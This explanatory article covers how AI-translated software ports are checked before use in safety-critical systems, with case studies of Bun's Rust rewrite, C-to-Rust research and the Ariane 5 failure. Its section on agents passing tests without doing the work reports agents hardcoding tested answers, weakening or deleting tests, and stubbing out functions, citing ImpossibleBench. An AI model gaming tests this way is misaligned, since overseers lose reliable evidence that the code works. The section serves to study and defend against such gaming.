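# Trusting AI-written code in safety-critical systems without full human review, and how ports are verified

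## Ports, preserved behaviour and safety-critical software

A port is a new program that reproduces an existing one, the original, in another programming language. Programmers used to write ports by hand, which was so expensive that most old software stayed in the language it was first written in. AI models now translate programs of a hundred thousand lines or more faster than anyone can read the result. Someone then has to decide whether to replace the original with a port that no one has read in full. A wrong decision can kill people if the program steers an aircraft or sets the dose of a drug.

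### Why organisations port old programs

Much of the current porting effort goes into moving programs from C to Rust. C dates from the 1970s and is used in everything from smartphones to space vehicles, according to DARPA (2024), the US Defense Department's research agency. Barrett-Wilt (2025), in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, adds aircraft control software. C leaves memory management to the programmer and does not stop a program from writing past the end of an array or using memory it has already freed. Attackers exploit these memory errors to take over machines. Wallach, in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, attributes roughly 70% of the reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows to such errors.

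Rust is a memory-safe language, meaning its compiler rejects code that could misuse memory unless the programmer marks it "unsafe". The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency jointly recommend such languages, and CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls them the most comprehensive mitigation for memory flaws. The protection is incomplete, however. Bae's *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (November 2026) reported memory-safety bugs in Rust's own core and standard libraries, some of which ordinary safe code could trigger.

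The other motive for porting is the software's age. Henriksson (2026), in *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation*, describes biology software in Perl or Fortran that laboratories still use, although it may no longer have a maintainer or anyone nearby who knows the language.

The price of rewriting code by hand held organisations back. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust), which Wallach manages, aims to automate the work at the quality a skilled Rust developer would reach. Six teams started in June 2025, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates what they produce. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026), from the Intel team, reports porting about 112,000 lines of C at an average of 55 cents for each of some 4,600 functions, data structures and variables, or about two cents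 a line before testing and repair. Outside the programme, Google has used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for reading images, in Rust, though InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) adds that such translations still need human oversight.

### The original as a source of right answers

A port is the easiest kind of AI-written code to check. Testing any program requires an oracle, meaning whatever determines the correct output. When a model writes a new program from a description, a person usually has to work out the correct result for each test from a text that rarely covers every case. For a port, the original program is the oracle. Testers run both programs on the same input and look for an explanation of any difference in output. Nobody needs to know the right answer in advance, so a machine can repeat the comparison millions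 of times.

Weaker checks miss many errors. Intel's 112,000-line port of the command-line program that comes with the libgit2 library compiled without any "unsafe" blocks, which established memory safety but not correct behaviour. The `git help` command ran, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed at once. Arvinte and Cornelius found that the translator had left several file operations as empty stubs, which a compiler accepts, and that in one place the translated code compared the addresses of two objects instead of their contents. With eight hours of a developer's time and about $6.50 of further model use, they got `git blame` to give bit-exact results on Git's own repository.

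This kind of oracle is awkward, though, because old programs often have few tests and no written specification of what they must do. Wallach asks what "equivalent" could mean if the code is the only specification.

### What counts as the same behaviour

Someone first has to choose which outputs to compare. Return values, written files and error codes are obvious candidates, while time and memory use are less obvious. For CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* defines a program's observable behaviour as whether it finishes, runs for ever or "goes wrong", together with the record of its input and output operations. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, compare single functions by their return values and any data reachable through their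 pointers. The definition in their paper covers only runs that finish.

Neither definition includes time. That is sensible for a compiler, whose users want faster code, but inadequate for a controller. The guidance unit of the Ariane 5 rocket worked to a base period of one millisecond, and its designers limited its processor load to 80%, according to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). A port that computed every value correctly but delivered some late could pass any comparison of values and still fail in such a unit. A port that needs more memory than the original may also run out on a small embedded computer without failing that comparison. Calling a port "equivalent" therefore means little without a list of the outputs that were compared.

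C adds another difficulty because its standard sets no result for some cases, which it calls undefined behaviour. Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language* gives the example of writing to element number 42 of a five-element array. C's designers wanted speed, so they did not require programs to check the index first, which takes time. The program may therefore crash, overwrite an unrelated value, or appear to work. Compilers may also assume that the bad case never happens and delete a later line of code that would have detected it. Svoboda adds that such bugs often stay hidden at the low optimisation settings that programmers use during development. The same C source can thus give one answer on the developer's machine and another in the product, which makes it a poor oracle for those inputs.

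Elsewhere C permits several results and lets the compiler pick. This small program, which adapts an example from Celeste (2026), in *Strict order of expression evaluation*, has two of them:

```c
#include <stdio.h>

int left(void)  { puts("left");  return 1; }
int right(void) { puts("right"); return 2; }

int main(void)  { return left() + right(); }
```

The sum is always 3. But C does not fix which function runs first, so the program may correctly print "left" and then "right", or the reverse. Rust evaluates from left to right, so a Rust port can print only "left" and then "right".

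Does the port behave like the original? If "same behaviour" means that both programs have exactly the same set of possible results, it does not, because the original has two and the port has one. Leroy calls that standard "too strong to be usable". The workable standard is refinement: everything the port can do is something the original was allowed to do. The port above passes, since "left, right" was always permitted. A port that printed "left" twice would fail. (The formal definition, which a later section gives, also requires that the original be free of undefined behaviour on the input in question.)

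Refinement also allows a port to remove security holes. Wallach shows a short C program that copies a user's password into an eight-byte buffer without checking its length, then prints a welcome if a success flag is set. A long enough password overflows into the flag and lets the user in. Strict equality with the compiled original would require the port to reproduce this flaw. Refinement places no requirement on what the port does with an input that overflows the buffer, and the Rust translation by Google's Gemini model just compares the two passwords.

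Wallach's example also happens to show that the same freedom can go too far. The stored password is eight characters long, and C adds a ninth byte to mark the end of a string, so the correct password overflows the buffer too. The original therefore has no defined behaviour on the one input it is meant to accept, and a port that did nothing at all, whatever the password, would count as a valid refinement. Anyone who knows what the program is for can see that this port is wrong, but the definition of refinement doesn't take the program's purpose into account.

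Real programs do depend on behaviour that the language doesn't guarantee. Celeste describes an experiment in which engineers made Microsoft's C++ compiler run functions in a strict order, as the language rules allowed. One of 26 tests on real-world code failed. A Rust port fixes the order in the same way, so it could break the same sort of program while remaining a correct refinement of it. A plain comparison of outputs will also wrongly reject the correct port if the compiled original happens to print "right" first. Testers often avoid such behaviour. Intel's tool produced ports that passed every test for 75 of 80 small TRACTOR projects, but Arvinte and Cornelius note that those tests cover only defined behaviour. A person has to decide what the port should do for the remaining inputs.

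### Safety-critical software

Software is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people. Cars, aircraft, railways and spacecraft each have their own safety standards, which commonly grade software by how bad a failure would be. This grade, called an assurance level, sets how rigorous the evidence must be before the software goes into service. The program that moves an aircraft's control surfaces therefore needs much stronger evidence than the one that runs the cabin screens. According to Leroy, testing is enough for low-assurance software, and it should expose the compiler's mistakes as well as the programmer's. For high-assurance software, he writes, testing reaches its limits, and developers add mathematical methods or replace tests with them. Some also turn off all compiler optimisations and review the machine-level code by hand. Developers in this field have thus long checked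 the output of translators they don't trust, but this takes a lot of work, and the volume of AI-written ports makes it harder to keep doing.

### Faithful and unsafe: Ariane 5 flight 501

A port can behave like its original and still be unsafe, as the loss of the first Ariane 5 shows. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement, ran practically the same software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

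The Inquiry Board traced the failure to a routine that aligns the unit before launch. The routine had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an old Ariane 4 requirement. It converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value exceeded that limit. The conversion raised an error, and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

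This code was reused without being translated into a new language, so it was not a port. It is a better example here for that reason, because no port could be more faithful. A comparison of the old and new units would have found no difference on any input, including those that caused the failure, because both units would have shut down at the same point. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. No one ran that test, and the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification.

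A safer program would have failed the comparison. The Inquiry Board recommended that a sensor keep sending its best estimate after an error, whereas the original stopped the processor, a decision "which finally proved fatal", according to the Board. This matters for ports to Rust, because a Rust program normally stops when it tries to use an array element that does not exist. Stopping defeats an attacker, but it may be the worst thing a computer can do in flight. It can be expensive on the ground too. Wallach mentions an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 that began when Rust code tried to use a value that was not there.

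A faithful translation also preserves ordinary bugs. If the original applies the wrong formula, a good port applies it too, and comparing the two programs shows no difference. Wallach's trivial example is a C program that greets the user by name and crashes without one. A mechanical translation into Rust is "bug-for-bug compatible" and still crashes. A person who rewrote the program by hand made it print an empty name instead.

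A careful reviewer with only the source code would probably not have prevented the Ariane 5 failure. Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this conversion error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the processor's workload, because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large margin. That reasoning was wrong for the velocity value, and the Inquiry Board found no reference to the reasoning in the code. A reviewer would have seen an unprotected conversion near several protected ones, with no explanation. To judge whether it was safe, the reviewer would have needed the new rocket's flight path and the argument behind the old decision. The Board therefore asked that justification documents get the same attention as code.

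How much a person must read therefore depends partly on how often the check accepts a port that differs from its original, and how serious the missed differences are. If the check is reliable enough, people can stop reading line by line for translation errors. Even with a perfect check, they must still review at least the choice of outputs to compare, the cases in which the original had no defined result, and the assumptions built into it about the world in which it would run.

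## Reusing the old program's test suite

Many programs come with a test suite, a set of inputs and the results their developers expected. If the original passes its suite, a port that behaves the same way should pass too, so a check exists before anyone starts translating. In May 2026, such a suite was the main evidence for replacing the core of Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, with about a million lines of Rust that no person had read in full.

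### Making the tests fit both programs

Tests for one program don't automatically work on another. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, starts its guide to porting with a sorting step. Some tests call the program from outside, as a user would, and look only at what comes back. Others call functions inside the original, which may have no counterpart in the port. For a program that sorts lines of text, an external test could look like this:

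```sh
printf 'pear\napple\n' | "$PROGRAM" > actual.txt
printf 'apple\npear\n' | cmp - actual.txt
```

`PROGRAM` can refer to the original or the port, whatever language each is written in. A test that called the original's `swap_lines` function would be useless for a port that used Rust's built-in sorting instead.

Agents, meaning AI models that edit files and run commands by themselves over many steps, then rewrite the external tests to run against both programs. A rewritten test may be less strict than the original, so Anthropic has other agents look for weakened assertions, the statements in a test that specify what the result must be.

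The suite itself needs testing before anyone relies on it. The original program has to pass, since a failure means that the test is wrong or depends on something other than the program. Deliberately broken code has to fail, which catches mistakes such as a harness that runs the original twice and never runs the port. A few planted bugs show only that the suite can fail. Mutation testing, covered in a later section, measures how often it catches bugs.

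The repair loop can then start. An agent takes a failing test, compares the two programs' source code and changes the port, and the tests run again. When the same mistake turns up in many places, Anthropic advises correcting the translation instructions that caused it and regenerating the affected files, rather than patching each one by hand.

The internal tests often cover situations that are hard to create from outside, such as running out of memory halfway through an operation, so leaving them out can leave those situations untested. A developer can translate these tests as well, but the translated tests are as new as the port, and both can contain the same misreading of the original.

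Some programs have no usable test suite. Mike Krieger of Anthropic ported an internal Python tool to 165,000 lines of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, over a weekend. Krieger had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both programs and treated any change in behaviour as a bug. After the port passed all seven, Claude wrote a larger set of tests and spent four nights running them and fixing what broke. According to Anthropic, this turned up small faults that the seven scenarios had missed and that no list of scenarios written in advance would have covered.

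### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside the browser, installs packages and bundles code for websites. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), reports more than 22 million downloads a month. Bun was originally written in Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer, as C does. JavaScript manages memory automatically, and combining the two had regularly caused crashes and memory leaks in Bun.

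Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did much of the port. Most of the published figures therefore come from people with an interest in the port's success.

Bun's tests were unusually suitable for reuse because they are written in TypeScript, so the team could run the same files against both the Zig and Rust versions. Willison (2026), a software developer commenting on Sumner's account, called this a crucial enabling factor because the tests could serve as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any implementation of the same behaviour should pass.

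The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide for the agents. The translation was deliberately literal, kept the old architecture and left improvements for later. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents worked in parallel, producing about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak, while other AI agents reviewed the changes.

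None of this code worked at first, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors once the agents had sorted out which parts depended on which. The agents fixed those errors and got simple commands to run before turning to the test suite. The first complete run on the team's build servers left 972 test files failing, and two days later 23 were failing. The full suite passed on Linux after another day and a half, and on Windows last. Sumner merged the port into Bun's main code on 14 May, 11 days after the start, in a change that added 1,009,272 lines. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

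Sumner gives these totals for the tests that passed:

| System | Assertions | Tests | Test files |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Debian Linux | 1,386,826 | 60,624 | 4,174 |
| macOS | 1,259,953 | 58,850 | 4,175 |
| Windows | 1,007,544 | 57,337 | 4,173 |

Sumner, who checked by hand that the tests were really running, says no one skipped or deleted any to get that result. The assertion count, which averages about 23 per test on Linux, is less informative than it looks because a loop that makes a similar comparison a thousand times adds a thousand to the total. It matters more which situations the 60,624 tests cover.

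A failed test didn't always mean the port was worse. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the original program would run out of stack space, the memory used to keep track of nested function calls. The port used less stack space and read the file successfully, so it failed the test. The test made a limitation of the old program a requirement. Deciding whether such a limit is intentional takes someone who knows what users depend on.

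Some outside evidence suggests that the port works in practice. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used it since 17 June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy. Prisma, a company that had trouble with memory leaks in Bun, ran the same leaking script on both versions. The Zig version used more and more memory until the system killed the process, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 repetitions. These are good signs for the memory problems that motivated the port, but they don't show that everything else stayed the same.

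### Regressions that passed the tests

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and failed in the Rust one. The team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different.

One involved Bun's development server, which keeps a record of the files it must reload when a programmer edits them. In simplified form, the original had this line:

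```zig
assert(insertStale(file) == expected_index);
```

The port had this one:

```rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected_index);
```

The function adds a file to the record and returns its position, which the assertion checks. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument before calling it and always adds the file. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro, which the compiler replaces with other code. In a debug build, which programmers use during development, that code performs the check. In a release build, the faster version that users receive, the compiler removes the whole expression, including the call that adds the file. As a result, release builds broke reloading in certain projects that used React, a library for building web pages, while debug builds kept working.

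A safe translation makes the call first and checks the result afterwards:

```rust
let index = insert_stale(file);
debug_assert!(index == expected_index);
```

Running the suite on debug builds could not have exposed this fault, however many tests it had. Even on a release build, a test could have exposed it only with the right kind of project and an edit at the right moment. For safety-critical software, the reused tests should run on the exact build that will go into service. A reviewer can also find this type of error without reading a million lines, because a text search for function calls inside `debug_assert!` produces a short list of suspects.

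Another regression began as unfinished work. Bun stores long filenames in a shared list, and when the main part of the list is full, further names go into overflow blocks. The original gave each block room for a quarter of the main list, or 2,048 names. The port contained a placeholder:

```rust
pub const BSS_OVERFLOW_BLOCK_SIZE: usize = 64;
```

A comment explained that 64 was a stand-in until a later phase supplied the real value. That never happened, and the maximum number of filenames fell from 8.4 million to 270,272. Both limits fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 overflow blocks:

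- With 2,048 names in a block: 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752.
- With 64 names in a block: 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272.

Real projects reached the lower limit and hit an old bug that the agents had translated faithfully from Zig. The code tried to use one block more than the array could hold. In the original, a project needed more than eight million long filenames to trigger it, so the bug was practically harmless. On macOS and Linux, the team had compiled the Zig code without bounds checks, so it would have written past the end of the array. Rust keeps those checks in release builds, so the port stopped with an error.

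The suite evidently had no project of that size. Tests usually sample small cases because large ones are slow, so they can easily miss a reduced capacity. Here too, a search would have worked better than general reading, since the comment described the value as temporary. Anthropic's guide requires agents to mark every uncertain translation with a `TODO(port)` comment, which makes such leftovers easy to list. Someone still has to make sure the list is empty before release.

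Sumner describes two more of the 19. When Bun read UTF-16 text, which uses two-byte units, the Zig code ignored a stray odd byte at the end, but the Rust library function that replaced it crashed the whole process. The other was cosmetic. The Zig code handled colour markers in a message before inserting the values, but the port handled them afterwards and sometimes damaged the inserted text, showing the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

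In both the filename and the UTF-16 cases, the port stopped on an error where the original would have carried on. The same response to an error led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket.

More regressions appeared after July. The first stable release of the Rust version came out on 20 August, and the notes for the next one, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), label 15 of the faults fixed as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and on macOS Bun could not find some addresses defined only on a private network. The notes don't separate translation errors from mistakes in new code, and 1.4.0 also added many new features and changed the memory allocator, according to the team's announcement, *Bun 1.4* (2026). It's therefore unclear how many of the 15 came from the port. The two regressions that *Bun v1.4.2* (2026) fixed a day later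 did not, because they first appeared in 1.4.1.

All 15 reached users even though the suite had grown in the meantime. Bun is meant to replace Node.js, the older and more widely used JavaScript runtime, and version 1.4 added 1,517 tests from Node.js's own suite. Tests from another project are valuable because the people who wrote them had different failures in mind than Bun's developers did, but they still cover only what someone thought to test.

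Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says that repeating the rewrite requires a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust test suite. Bun had both, but at least 19 regressions still got through. Bun's team could fix them after the merge, but a regression in a car's brakes may first show up as an accident, so a reused test suite can't be the only reason for leaving the code unread.

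### How agents pass tests without doing the work

Agents in the repair loop work until the tests pass, which they can achieve without translating the program correctly. An agent can write code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers. It can also weaken a test, for instance by replacing an exact comparison with a check that there is some output, or it can skip or delete the test.

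Suppose a program has to recognise leap years, and its tests try 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. This function passes all four:

```rust
fn is_leap_year(year: u32) -> bool {
    year == 2000 || year == 2024
}
```

It will be wrong in 2028.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this behaviour in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent that followed the instructions would fail, so every pass was a sign of cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of the time on one group of tasks from real software projects. Hiding the tests from the agents brought cheating close to zero. The 76% figure doesn't carry over directly to ports, where an honest solution normally exists, and newer models may behave differently. But the experiment shows that a passing test can be weak evidence when the agent can see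 or change the test.

Something similar happened during the Bun port when Sumner asked for all parts of the program to compile. Agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs. Intel's translator had left the same kind of gap in its port of libgit2. The Bun agents also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem disappeared within hours. The test suite will expose a stub only if one of its tests needs the missing function.

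Agents should have no permission to change the tests, and a script should compare the test files with the approved copies before anyone accepts the port. If some tests have to change, a person can read every change to them, even when the port itself is too long to read. The script should also count the tests and assertions that ran, because a test that never starts produces no failure. Sumner's manual check for skipped tests served this purpose.

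Protecting the test files does not prevent special cases inside the port, but held-out inputs, which the agents never see while they write or repair the code, can expose them. In the leap-year example, a single held-out test for 2028 is enough. Held-out tests must stay out of the repair loop, because once an agent has changed the port in response to a failed test, that test no longer provides independent evidence and the team needs a new one.

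It also helps if agents don't report their own test results. In the process Anthropic recommends, agents submit patches, and a separate program rebuilds the port, runs the affected tests and returns the results. Anthropic recommends this for efficiency, because rebuilding is slow, but it also means nobody has to rely on an agent's claim that the tests passed.

### A weaker judge: benchmark scores for Codex CLI

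Some programs can give different outputs for the same input, which rules out most exact tests of the whole program. For example, Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, sends a user's request to a language model and carries out the commands the model generates, which vary from run to run. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes porting Codex CLI from Rust to Python at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The original had about 649,000 lines, and the port was less than a tenth as long.

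Wang and Sengupta tested the port with 2,621 new Python tests that mirrored the original Rust tests, instead of running the Rust tests on it. The first complete translation passed all the new tests, but it then solved none of the 80 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which include compiling an operating-system kernel and cracking a password hash.

That contrast is less damning than it sounds, because the score of zero arose when the adapter connecting the port to the benchmark bypassed most of the program. With the full program running, the port scored 31.3%, against 47.5% for the original. The remaining faults are better evidence of the tests' limits. The port described one of its tools in a format that OpenAI's servers rejected, so every request fell back to an older interface. No unit test, which checks one small part in isolation, had revealed this. Installing the port also changed the Python packages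 on the machine, which broke tasks that depended on them. A unit test would be unlikely to detect this, because the damage was outside the program.

After several rounds of repairs, the port solved 34 tasks and the original 38. Wang and Sengupta call this near-parity. The individual tasks give a less reassuring picture:

| | Port solved it | Port failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original solved it | 25 | 13 |
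| Original failed | 9 | 33 |

The two programs' outcomes differed on 22 of the 80 tasks, and the port failed on about a third of the tasks that the original had solved. Wang and Sengupta attribute the differences to the model's randomness and to small differences in the environment. They may be right. If each program were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those 22 tasks, a split at least as uneven as the observed 13 to 9 would occur about half the time. The scores are therefore not good evidence that the port is worse, but 80 tasks are too few to show that it is equally good. Running the original several times and counting how often its outcomes changed would help to separate chance from translation errors.

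Changes that make a port less faithful can also raise its benchmark score. Wang and Sengupta added recovery from certain server errors, which the original lacks. They also fixed a fault that both programs shared: when the account's usage allowance ran out, the server sent back empty responses, and the agent treated them as finished work. Both changes are improvements, but a better score after them doesn't show whether the rest of the translation is correct.

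On a second benchmark, which tests repairs to real Python projects, the port solved 59 of 80 tasks and the original solved 56. For a coding assistant, a similar success rate may be all that users want. It isn't enough for a program that controls a machine, because new successes can offset new failures in the total. Before such a port went into service, someone would have to explain why it failed each of the 13 tasks that only the original solved.

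## Running the old and new programs on the same inputs

Differential testing treats the original program's output as correct, so it can check the new program on inputs that no test suite contains. A test harness runs both programs on each input and reports any difference between their outputs. Generating large numbers of inputs automatically is called fuzzing. How strongly a run with no differences supports the port depends on which inputs the generator can produce and which outputs the harness compares.

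### A bug that almost any input exposes

Eniser, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs*, had language models translate functions from real projects into Rust. One function, from a sound-card emulator, packs four bytes into a single 32-bit number. With shorter names, it looks like this in C:

```c
uint32_t pack(uint8_t a, uint8_t b, uint8_t c, uint8_t d) {
    return a | (b << 8) | (c << 16) | (d << 24);
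}
```

Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, found a faulty Rust version among the released files. In simplified form:

```rust
fn pack(a: u8, b: u8, c: u8, d: u8) -> u32 {
    a as u32
        + b.wrapping_shl(8) as u32
        + c.wrapping_shl(16) as u32
        + d.wrapping_shl(24) as u32
}
```

C converts each byte to a 32-bit integer before shifting it, so `b << 8` multiplies `b` by 256. The Rust code shifts first and widens afterwards. A byte has only eight bits, and `wrapping_shl` turns a shift of 8, 16 or 24 places into a shift of zero. The port therefore just adds the four bytes. For the input (24, 211, 56, 46), the two programs compute:

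- Original: 24 + 211 × 256 + 56 × 65,536 + 46 × 16,777,216 = 775,475,992.
- Port: 24 + 211 + 56 + 46 = 337.

The core of a harness that finds this bug takes a few lines, in which `pack_c` is the original C function:

```rust
for _ in 0..1_000_000 {
    let [a, b, c, d] = random_bytes();
    if d >= 128 { continue; } // undefined in C
    let expected = unsafe { pack_c(a, b, c, d) };
    assert_eq!(pack(a, b, c, d), expected, "input {a} {b} {c} {d}");
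}
```

The loop skips inputs whose last byte is 128 or more, because shifting such a byte 24 places overflows C's signed 32-bit integer, which is undefined behaviour. That leaves 2^31 inputs, on which the original's result exceeds the port's by 255b + 65,535c + 16,777,215d. This difference is zero only when b, c and d are all zero, so the programs agree on just 256 inputs, one for each value of a. A single random input has about a 1 in 8.4 million chance of missing the bug. A handwritten test could easily miss it, since `pack(1, 0, 0, 0)` is a natural first test and gives 1 in both languages.

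Eniser and colleagues' fuzzer had rejected this version. According to Hassnain, they released it instead of the translation that later passed. A team can avoid this mistake by storing a cryptographic hash of the file that passed and checking the file they plan to ship against it before release.

### Giving both programs the same values

Bytes are easy to share because C and Rust store them the same way, but most real data is harder. C code often passes an array as a memory address without its length, whereas a Rust vector stores its length. Two C pointers may also refer to the same object, in which case the harness has to recreate that link in the port's input. *Syzygy* (Shetty, Jain et al., 2024) recovered this information by tracking memory allocations while the C program ran.

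With a function `convert` that turns C data into the equivalent Rust data, the harness checks this rule for every input `x`:

```text
convert(original(x)) = port(convert(x))
```

Converting the original program's output must give the same value as running the port on the converted input. An error in `convert` can cause false alarms or hide real differences, for example by dropping a trailing byte that only one program produced.

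*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) used direct calls to test Rust ports of 50 C files, 30 of them from automotive software. A fuzzer supplied raw bytes, and an automatically generated harness turned them into arguments and global variables. The harness then called the C function and, through an interface between the two languages, the Rust function. Explicit conversion code let the testers choose which C and Rust values should correspond.

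Eniser and colleagues instead wrote the data as JSON, a text format that most languages can read, and matched the fields of each structure by name. This takes less custom code, but the port has to keep the original's field names, and some Rust types have no automatic JSON form. Standard JSON also cannot represent infinity or "not a number", which C arithmetic can produce, so a JSON harness needs special handling to test them. Whole command-line programs don't need this conversion, since both versions can read the same files and arguments.

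The harness can fail even when the port is fine. In *RustAssure*, Bai and Palit (2025) examined 31 compilable functions from Eniser and colleagues' system. Only 10 got through that system's fuzzing stage, because the fuzzer crashed on others. Bai and Palit's own method, which analyses many inputs at once symbolically, found 25 of the 31 equivalent. Weiss and colleagues had a file whose tests failed because the model had turned a C macro into a Rust function, so the harness looked for a C function that didn't exist. Such cases should count as untested, not as passed.

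### Deciding what counts as a difference

A function can return the right value and still corrupt other data, so Eniser and colleagues compared the whole program state, including data the function had changed. For a complete program, the harness should also capture written files, exit codes and error messages. Comparing only a summary of the output is a much weaker test. Shetty and colleagues ported Zopfli, a compression program of about 3,000 lines, and compared how much each version shrank its input. A corrupted file can be as short as a correct one, so comparing the compressed bytes would have been stricter.

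Exact comparison, on the other hand, produces false alarms. Computers round floating-point numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. For some functions, Hassnain accepted differences of up to one part in a million, or 0.000001 for values below 1. That is reasonable for a single calculation, but a controller that adds an error of 0.000001 to a running total 1,000 times a second could be off by 3.6 after an hour. Someone who knows how much error the machine can withstand therefore has to set the tolerance.

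If a program lists files in no particular order, the harness can also sort both lists before comparing them. It must not sort a list of motor commands, whose order matters. Testers often remove details such as folder names too, and treat the wording of error messages separately. Hassnain recorded differences that appeared only in the error stream but didn't count them as defects. Each of these rules removes false alarms but can also cause the comparison to miss a real fault, so a person should read the rules even if nobody reads the port.

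The harness also has to detect inputs for which C defines no result. Weiss and colleagues ignored inputs that crashed the C function, and counted a crash only when the Rust function alone crashed. Hassnain ran the C code with tools that detect memory errors and other undefined behaviour, using two compilers and three optimisation levels. An input counted only if the tools found nothing and the results stayed the same. Hassnain still had to exclude two cases by hand. In one, the C program read memory that it had never set, and the tools missed it.

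### Choosing the inputs

Random inputs revealed the byte-packing bug immediately, but a million of them didn't reveal a bug in the Zopfli port. Hassnain found that the port produces no output for an empty file, whereas the original writes a short final block that marks the end of the compressed data. The original C code uses a `do … while` loop, which runs once before checking whether there is anything left to compress, while the port behaves as if the check came first.

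Shetty and colleagues had tested it on a million inputs totaling over 20 gigabytes and reported that all of them passed. Every input had between 10 and 10 million characters, so the generator could never have produced an empty one. A single test with an empty file exposes the bug, which no number of inputs of those lengths would have found.

Testers therefore deliberately add boundary values, such as zero, one, the largest number allowed and an empty file. For integer arguments, Hassnain's scripts used both ends of the range, powers of two and the numbers next to them.

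A coverage-guided fuzzer changes an input at random and keeps the new version if it makes the program run code that earlier inputs didn't reach. In five minutes per function, Eniser and colleagues' fuzzer ran an average of 97% of the lines. This helps to find rarely used branches, but a test can run a faulty line without triggering the bug. For example, the call `pack(1, 0, 0, 0)` runs every line of the byte-packing function and misses the bug. The same limit applies to Zopfli's tests, which covered 95% of the original's lines.

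Adversarial testing searches for inputs on which the old and new programs give different outputs. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ACToR, a system with two AI agents. The first translates the C program into Rust until the port passes 15 starting tests. The second reads both versions, looks for likely mistakes and writes a fuzzer for that program. It then adds three tests on which the port's output differs from the original's, and the first agent must fix the port without failing any earlier test. A separate script confirms that the original runs each new test properly and that the port's output differs.

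On six C programs averaging 424 lines, ten rounds of this raised the share of tests passed from 89.2% to 98.2%. The tests were handwritten, and neither agent saw them. A stronger model working without the second agent reached 94.7%. After the ten rounds, about one test in 55 still failed, even though the programs were short enough for a person to read.

Li and colleagues also compared ACToR with a version whose second agent only tried to run more of the C code. On 57 standard command-line utilities, ACToR's ports passed 95.1% of the coverage-driven version's tests, while that version's ports passed 58.4% of ACToR's. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because ACToR chose its tests to expose translation errors and the other version did not. But on the six smaller programs, the coverage-driven tests ran more of the C code than ACToR's did, and the ports developed with them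 still failed most of ACToR's tests.

The second agent kept changing its fuzzer. In the logs for ten programs, Li and colleagues counted 127 edits, 94 of which switched the fuzzer to a different kind of input, often because the existing version had stopped finding anything. So when a fuzzer finds nothing overnight, the port may still have bugs that a different kind of input would reveal.

It matters who chooses the inputs. Schesch and Ernst, in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, describe another system, confusingly named ACTOR, in which the agent that tests the port also repairs it. They warn that such tests tend to cover the code paths the agent already understands. In one benchmark, 26 ports passed the supplied tests only after the agent had seen those tests. For 21 of these ports, the tests' expected results differed from what the C program produced. The other five had real translation errors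 that the agent's own comparison had missed.

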